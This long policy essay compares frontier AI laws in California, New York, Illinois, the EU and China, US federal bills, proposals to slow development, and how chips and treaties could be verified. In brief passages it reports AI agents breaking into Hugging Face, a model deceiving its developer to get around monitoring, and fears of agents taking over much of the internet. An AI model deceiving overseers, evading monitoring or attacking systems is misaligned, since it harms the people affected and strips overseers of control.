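| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Register, publish a safety framework | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the weights |
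| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
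| Power to stop a model | No | No | Yes |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, which takes effect on the same day as New York's. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. That makes it stricter than the September accord, which has no penalties. The effect of the audits will probably depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did with the factories in Gujarat.

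The strict deadlines for reporting incidents apply only to narrowly defined incidents. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that SB 53 did not require a report.

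A short deadline also helps little if the company hasn't noticed the incident. A 72-hour limit that starts when the developer learns of an incident would not have made OpenAI search its old records sooner for the breach of Australia's health-care system.

### What a fine costs a large developer

The smallest company that counts as large under California's revenue test has sales of just over $500 million a year. For that company, the maximum fine for one violation is

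$1 million / $500 million = 0.2 per cent of a year's sales

or about 18 hours' revenue. For a company with sales of $20 billion it is 0.005 per cent, or 26 minutes. The European maximum grows with the company, and would be $600 million in the second case.

In the earlier example of two competing companies, the expected fine had to exceed $2 billion to make being careful more profitable than cutting corners, whatever the rival did. A $1 million fine is far below that, even if the state catches every violation. A fine of 3 per cent of sales would exceed it only for a company with more than about $67 billion in sales, and only if detection were certain. The profits in that example were invented, and a smaller gain from cheating would need a smaller fine. But a company that expects to gain even tens of millions of dollars by launching early has little financial reason to fear a single fine in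 California or New York.

A company caught lying about its safety tests could face lawsuits from customers and investors as well as fines. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has more to lose from an official finding that it lied than from the fine. Whistleblower protection also makes it more likely that someone outside the company will hear about the lie. These effects are hard to predict, and they are weakest where the company's promise was vague.

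### What the European Union can do

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, explain the models to companies that build products on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can try to show that the model is not so risky. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. That power answers part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047, since R1's base model used only a third of the European threshold but the Commission could still designate a model like it. Developers of these models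 must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

The act leaves many of the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and campaign groups and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the act by following the code, while one that doesn't is still bound by the act and has to persuade the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included none of the leading Chinese developers.

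For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can order the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. These powers resemble the US Commerce Department's in the June order against Fable 5, but the act sets out the duties and procedure in advance, and the developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

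As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet ordered a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Four months is too short to tell whether it is reluctant to do so, especially as the case against X suggests that European investigations can take years. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The speed of the procedure could matter more than the size of the fine, because if the Commission needs six months to prove that a model is dangerous, open-weight models may have caught up with it by then.

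The act exempts a developer from preparing most of the documentation if it publishes a model's weights under a free licence, along with information about the model's design and use. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a powerful open model has to meet the same safety duties as a closed one.

Those duties have to work before release, because a recall order cannot bring back published weights. A Chinese developer with no European office could also ignore the order. The Commission would have a better chance of enforcing the rules against European businesses that use the model. Under its guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product for the European market can become responsible for the model if the original developer has excluded Europe. Enforcement against these businesses would keep a dangerous open model out of mainstream products, but criminals could still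 download it.

### Congress and the states

The United States has no comparable federal law. Congress has spent much of its time on the issue debating whether states should be allowed to pass their own laws.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. In December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order.

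State AI laws currently burden companies far less than the number of bills suggests, though supporters of federal control say that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. Fewer than 150 became law, and they cover subjects as different as deepfakes and biased hiring decisions. Only three states have passed comprehensive safety rules for frontier developers, and those rules overlap a great deal. For example, a developer that meets the shortest reporting deadline will usually meet the others too. The burden could become serious if 20 more states wrote conflicting rules.

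Later proposals offered some federal safety rules in exchange for limits on the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would probably have suspended much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

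In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, place heavier duties on larger developers, and make these standards uniform across the country.

Senate negotiators went further, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Their draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. It would also have overridden state AI laws. The states would have lost their disclosure laws, but none of those laws includes the power to block a model. That could be a good trade for the public if the federal government were willing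 to use this power, but otherwise the public would have less protection than before.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), rejected such trades in a letter to Senate leaders that Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups also signed. The groups wanted Congress to set binding standards and require independent audits as a minimum, and to let the states add to them. By late September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

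### Two bills and two objections

Individual senators had meanwhile introduced their own bills. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, lists three, none of which had been scheduled for a vote. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the "kill switch" bill. Fellow Republican Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it within days, arguing that Congress first needed to understand AI regulation better. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, agreed with Paul.

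This kind of switch is practical for a hosted model such as Fable 5, but it would not work on downloaded weights. Requiring one for every copy would effectively ban open models, a problem that SB 1047 avoided.

On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A Republican objected, and a single objection is enough to block such a request (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release.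 They would have to report a safety or security incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

A 45-day wait between giving the board access and release would have delayed OpenAI's Astra, which came out in the first days of September. If OpenAI had given the board access on 7 August, when it first suspected Critical hacking ability, it could have released Astra on 21 September at the earliest. If it had waited until it confirmed the ability on 1 September, the earliest date would have been 16 October. Either delay is noticeable in such a fast market, but much shorter than the roughly three months by which leading closed models were ahead of open ones.

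How the board used the time would matter more. Commey suggests a procedure that would suit such a review. For each group of likely users, the reviewers estimate how long the group would take to find an adequate substitute if the developer withheld the model, and how much a release would add to the group's abilities by a chosen date. They also count the people whom a public release would equip for the first time. They measure separately how much the safeguards deter misuse and how often they obstruct legitimate work. A board that asked only whether a model could do something dangerous would miss most of this, and might hold back a model when people could already download an equivalent for free.

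Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, described AI development as a race with China and warned against legislating hastily.

His worry about concentrated authority is reasonable, and the June order against Fable 5 came from that same department. Judges could protect a company from a politically motivated decision, though they know less about AI than a specialised board would and may take longer. Congress could use both by letting the board act first and giving the company a quick appeal to a court. Cruz's argument about haste is harder to reconcile with his own position. He shared the concern about safety warnings and was working on a bill about catastrophic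 risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. When asked the same day why the public should trust technology leaders to police themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people."

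The Senate never voted on these bills, so neither objection proves that a majority opposed them. Warner's general approach had some Republican support. In an article published that day, Josh Hawley of Missouri called for compulsory testing before release. Thom Tillis of North Carolina preferred to start with rules the industry thought it could follow, perhaps with certification similar to international quality standards.

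Warner said he would keep pushing his bill but expected Congress to stay away until after the elections on 3 November. Schatz wanted the Senate to take up the subject between the elections and the start of the new Congress in January. In December, when Microsoft asked Congress to make government tests compulsory, developers still had no general federal duty to submit models for testing.

The administration's system remained voluntary and hard for outsiders to examine. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging national security risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In October, Democrats were still pressing the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).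 Companies can hardly plan for a standard they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether the government has applied it.

### Florida asks a court to step in

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, tried to restrict OpenAI without waiting for a new law. On 28 September he asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against the company (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The injunction would stop OpenAI from building new AI models without independent safeguards and from letting minors use ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Uthmeier argued that the company could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

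Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* explains that the request is part of a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Sam Altman of spurring young people to crime and violence. The suit relies on consumer-protection law. A federal judge had sent it back to state court earlier that month (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). No ruling on the injunction has been reported.

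The request to keep minors in Florida off a product that allegedly harms them is much stronger than the request to stop OpenAI from building models, because it is a familiar use of consumer law. Using that law to stop model development would be unusual, since most of the work happens outside Florida and a model in training has no consumers yet. OpenAI could also object that one state's court would be setting the pace of research for the whole country. A judge would also have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard without a statutory definition.

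Even so, Uthmeier asked for something OpenAI partly did voluntarily when it invited outside assessors in November. The difference is that a court could punish OpenAI for sending them away.

### China controls services, not copies

China had a working approval system for generative AI before either California or the EU. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public in mainland China a generative service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. By the end of 2024, the national internet regulator had accepted 302 services. A service that hasn't filed can't lawfully launch, and regulators can suspend one that breaks the rules.

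For the assessment, companies must follow a technical standard from 2024 and test the model on questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 per cent of its answers to a sample must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The last limit guards against overcautious safeguards, which can make a model useless. American law on frontier models mostly does not address this problem.

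However, many of the risks are political. The first category in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", including threats to state power. A model could pass by avoiding forbidden subjects and still be good at hacking. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, for example, helped with attacks in CAISI's tests, but CAISI tested the downloaded weights, and the public service in China might have answered differently.

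The measures also exempt research and services that are not open to the public in China. They would not have covered a break-in by an unreleased model during a company's own tests, and they do not control what people abroad do with downloaded weights. In February 2025, less than a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. DeepSeek's own service in China still had to follow Chinese rules.

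China can therefore control how people in China use a model through an ordinary app, while copies of the same model circulate freely elsewhere. Similarly, the EU can restrict a model within Europe but has no power over copies in China.

### How the usual objections hold up

Some government bodies clearly understand AI well enough to regulate it, although opponents of these laws often say that regulators don't. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI show this understanding, but neither body can punish a developer. California's incident reports go to an emergency office better known for handling earthquakes and wildfires. The Commerce Department had CAISI's experts available when it shut down Fable 5 but still published no technical case for the order. Often it is the office making the decision that lacks expertise, which a legislature can fix more easily than a general lack of knowledge.

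A second worry is that rules protect large companies from small rivals, as happened under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after the law took effect in 2018. Concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 per cent, and Google gained relative to smaller suppliers. Both effects faded over the rest of the year. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, linked the law to the loss of about a third of the apps in Google's store and a drop of about half in new apps.

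The GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, while the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act start at $500 million in revenue. A start-up below that threshold spends almost nothing to comply and may even gain an advantage. The European rules are more likely to burden small companies because their threshold depends on compute, not income, so a young company with one very large model and few customers has to meet the full safety duties. That is hard on the company but defensible, since a developer's low income doesn't make its model less dangerous.

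Companies also warn that strict rules will drive development elsewhere. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have also stayed in California since SB 53 took effect. Moving their offices would not help them much, because the RAISE Act covers any model that a company offers in New York, wherever the company builds it. But the existing American rules are so light that companies' staying is little evidence of whether a law like SB 1047 would have driven them away.

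Companies are more likely to withhold a product from one market than to move their laboratories. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-reading Llama models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, although the main dispute concerned data protection. Users don't always accept such limits. In spring 2023, ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks because of action by the country's data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, more Italians used tools that hide their location. The service returned after OpenAI changed its privacy notices and age checks.

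## Proposals to stop or slow development

The American and European laws on frontier models set conditions for developing and releasing them, but none limits how capable AI may become or how fast it may advance. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and eventually the heads of leading companies have asked for such limits. An open letter, a statement on superintelligence and an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei drew the most attention.

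| | Open letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Nothing outright, but frontier models would improve more slowly |
| For how long | At least six months | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it | No fixed term; Amodei hopes to gain a year or two |
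| Who would enforce it | Companies, or governments if they refused | Not specified | Outside evaluators, then democratic governments, then a deal that includes China |
| Prominent supporters | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon | Sam Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis |
| What followed | No leading developer announced a pause | No ban in the United States or China | Evaluators inside some companies, but no common speed limit |

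### From a pause to a slower pace

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the 2023 letter eight days after GPT-4 came out. More than 30,000 people signed it. The signatories wanted developers to use the six-month pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts could check. Instead, Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July.

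In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people much, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research, since nobody could have learned how OpenAI's 2026 agents would behave by observing GPT-4. It is a weaker argument about rules, because legislators did not need better models to start setting up inspections.

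The same institute organised the 2025 statement, a single sentence that more than 100,000 people have signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at almost every mental task, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Existing products could stay on sale under such a ban. But a developer might learn that a model was superintelligent only after training it, and the organisers did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed. A law based on the statement would need some limit that an inspector could measure before training.

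In June 2026, Anthropic itself suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

Amodei's September essay was more detailed and less drastic. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents with similar motives and greater abilities could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

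1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

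Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit evaluators. Industry-wide limits did not follow, and President Trump rejected a slowdown before the month ended.

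In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for a law instead. Among other things, the law would make a company wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) projects that this waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which he thinks would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it lasted. Another of Anthropic's steps, a six-week delay to one pre-training run,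 gains only two or three days in his model, though he suspects the model understates this. The gains are small partly because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

Other critics question Amodei's commercial interests more than his plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already noted in June that Anthropic reportedly filed for its share sale days before it first suggested a pause. A slowdown can benefit the leading company, but the law Amodei wants would also bind Anthropic, and a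 company about to sell shares has reasons to promise investors faster growth.

Karpf's objection to the evaluators is stronger. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can report that the company broke a commitment, but for now nobody has to act on the report.

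### Meta, Nvidia and Beijing

Mark Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that delaying a release "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead. He would rather give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training continues. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (Business Times, 2026) reports his belief that companies already have strong commercial and legal reasons to make their models safe. He has also said that Meta itself held back its Muse model for months.

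One month is also a small part of the American lead, which was still about three months in early December 2026. If American companies released every model a month later than planned, they would lose one month in total and could still use the models internally.

A permanently slower pace would reduce the American lead more. If American developers worked at 80 per cent of their previous speed and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a three-month lead would be gone in 15 months (3 / 0.2). This assumes that Chinese companies don't depend on American ones for ideas, which is only partly true.

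Zuckerberg also has an argument that doesn't depend on the race. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) quotes his objection to the belief that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power". A limit on development would leave the strongest existing models with the few companies that own them. That is a drawback, especially for a company like Meta that is trying to catch up, but an agency could reduce it by making the owners give others access.

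Jensen Huang had opposed a slowdown two days before Amodei's essay. His company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if development slowed. In *'All Together Now' in AI*, Parekh (2026) describes the first response of both the US and Chinese governments as a "pass".

The two governments took a smaller step when China's president visited Washington later in September. By Amodei's account, the White House moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow AI development. China's draft export controls in October likewise restricted the spread of some AI technology abroad but not its development at home.

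Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to threaten restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Amodei wants to cooperate with China while keeping American export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that he supports for this purpose. The controls give the United States something to offer in a negotiation, but only if it is willing to relax them.

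Americans would probably welcome some kind of slowdown in AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The poll did not cover whether they would accept a slowdown if China kept developing AI at its current pace.

### Why the proposals rely on compute

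The largest training runs need thousands of advanced chips in one place for months, and only a few firms make those chips. Governments can therefore regulate the chipmakers, even though they can't withdraw a method that has already been published.

A rough calculation shows the scale. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice:

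10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer needs about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, the chips draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. An electricity company would notice such a customer, and a satellite could probably spot the building.

The number of chips needed falls as methods improve. At the rate Mertens and colleagues measured, a developer could match the result of this run about two and a half years later with some 3,900 chips, or fewer if the chips were faster. Anthropic expects this trend to continue. According to The Decoder, the company wants officials to review compute thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace them with thresholds based on what a model can do. Capability thresholds are harder to use in a treaty, because inspectors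 can count chips without learning the other side's secrets but can't test a model they have never seen.

Limits on computing power are much better at preventing new models than at containing existing ones, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), both countries would declare their compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

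A chip register would record every advanced chip from the factory to its current owner. Inspectors would not have to look at them all. If an owner has secretly moved a fraction f of its registered chips elsewhere, the chance that a random check of n chips finds at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of registered chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But the check cannot detect unregistered chips, such as those sold before the register existed or made in a secret factory.

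The Chip Security Act, one of the bills Amodei supports, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. One method is to send a chip a coded message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Smugglers could keep a chip offline, but a chip that doesn't reply would give inspectors a reason to ask to see it.

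Inspections of data centres would show whether the declared chips were there and how much electricity they used. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. When DeepSeek trained R1 by trial and error, the model spent much of its time writing answers, which from outside looks much like serving customers. Detailed records would help distinguish training from serving customers, but they could also reveal commercial or military secrets. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger the country that allows it.

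Reports of large training runs cost the least but depend most on developers' honesty. Inspectors could check them against the register and electricity meters, and investigate if chips reported as idle had drawn full power for three months. They would still miss a run just below the reporting threshold, a model distilled from another, and the many small experiments that lead to a better training method.

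A country would need unregistered chips in an undeclared building to evade all three checks. Hiding 29,000 chips would be very difficult, but hiding 3,900 might not be.

### How long an agreement could last

Even a reliable check helps little if it finds cheating too late for the other side to respond. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled this problem with one country six months ahead of another.

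The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by picking up ideas from the leader. The ideas close a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. In a simplified version with a constant speed of research, if the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δ × (gap when the leader stops) / a

The u in this formula is the size of the contribution from leaked ideas relative to the follower's own work. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because there is less to copy as the gap closes. A 12-month catch-up requires u to be about 3.9, which means leaks must supply around 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

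If both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, a country that starts cheating later can advance faster, because compute doubles every six months in Gan's example. The leader has 12 months before it falls behind if the follower cheats on the first day, 8.6 months if the follower starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two, even though the visible gap has not changed.

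Gan then asks when cheating pays. He gives each country 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without a timely response, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival restarts. If p is the chance of getting caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 · p + 3.2 · (1 − p), which means p ≥ 32 per cent

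The less time there is to respond, the more intensive the monitoring must be to reach that chance. But neither country will accept monitoring that takes away more than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. With the number of points Gan assumes monitoring takes away, both countries will accept it only while the response time is at least 6.9 months. The response time drops below that in month 18.9 of the pause.

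| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The last row points to a dilemma for negotiators, because a large American lead makes an agreement easier to police, but Salib expects China to reject an agreement that preserves that lead.

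The dates depend heavily on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. He writes that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control, and he assumes how long the follower would have to respond if the leader cheated. He takes his other figures from a scenario in which an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, but his payoffs imply lower risks. If the risk were as high as in that scenario, a country that caught its rival cheating would be too afraid to restart the race, so threatening to restart it would not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause would eventually make the threat believable, but the two countries would then cooperate only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

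A 32 per cent chance of detection is also a low standard for a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe, since anyone who cheated would succeed about two times in three. In Gan's example, detecting 90 per cent of attempts in time would lower each country's score by about 5.2 points, even on the first day, while cooperation adds only 1.5.

The most robust result is that the response time shrinks while compute grows. Negotiators could therefore stop it from shrinking by limiting the number of chips as well as their use, at least until better methods made the existing chips more productive. Without such a limit or much cheaper monitoring, the five-year pause in Plan A looks too long for Gan's example.

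His results also give Zuckerberg some support. A leader that stops alone can safely wait up to 12 months, so a one-month delay is within the limit. But a domestic ceiling on monthly risk raises the overall chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent when the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most when its models are already very capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

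### Technologies that people have held back

Opponents of a pause often say that nobody can stop a technology. Biologists and governments have restrained several, even after the methods became public.

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Two of the eleven, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented the method and published it the year before. Researchers observed the pause until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work, then made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them as experiments proved safer than people had feared.

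The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the closest precedent for the 2023 letter, and it shows that scientists can stop for half a year while they agree on rules. But the field was small, depended on public money and had almost nothing to sell yet. AI developers are companies with investors and competitors, and no single funder can make them wait.

Bans on human reproductive cloning have lasted much better. Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep and published their method in 1997, and dozens of countries have since banned using it to make babies. Nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a person. Cloning also faces physical obstacles, since it requires human eggs, skilled embryologists and women willing to carry the pregnancies. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and a similar failure rate in humans would be horrifying. Few people want a clone. Generative AI has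 no comparable natural obstacle, and more than a billion people use it.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls using CRISPR, a cheap tool that had been public since 2012. Chinese rules already forbade this. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and prominent scientists called for a worldwide moratorium. His project also produced a third child, but nobody else is publicly known to have repeated the experiment, although American start-ups had begun research towards it by 2025.

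Anyone who wants to repeat He Jiankui's editing of human embryos still needs a fertility clinic and a doctor willing to lose their licence. Controlling embryo editing is therefore more like controlling hosted AI models, where a company can refuse a customer, than controlling models with open weights. But the authorities learned what He had done only after the twins were born, so violations of similar limits on AI might also be discovered too late.

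Nuclear weapons are the best comparison for a limit on compute. Much of the physics is public. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from open sources, and their design was credible. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. The main obstacle is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large, expensive plants to make. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, international inspectors track this material in countries that have promised not to build weapons.

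The nuclear non-proliferation system has failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme until 1991 despite inspections, and North Korea left the treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006. But the system has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for half a century, far longer than any restriction on an AI model has lasted.

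Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, traceable and hard to make, but they have millions of harmless users, so an AI treaty would burden far more people than nuclear inspections do. A thief who copies a model's weights can also share them with everyone, which isn't possible with a stolen bomb. Physics fixes how much uranium a simple bomb needs, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI. Negotiators would therefore have to lower a compute limit every few years just to keep the same models out of reach, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters.
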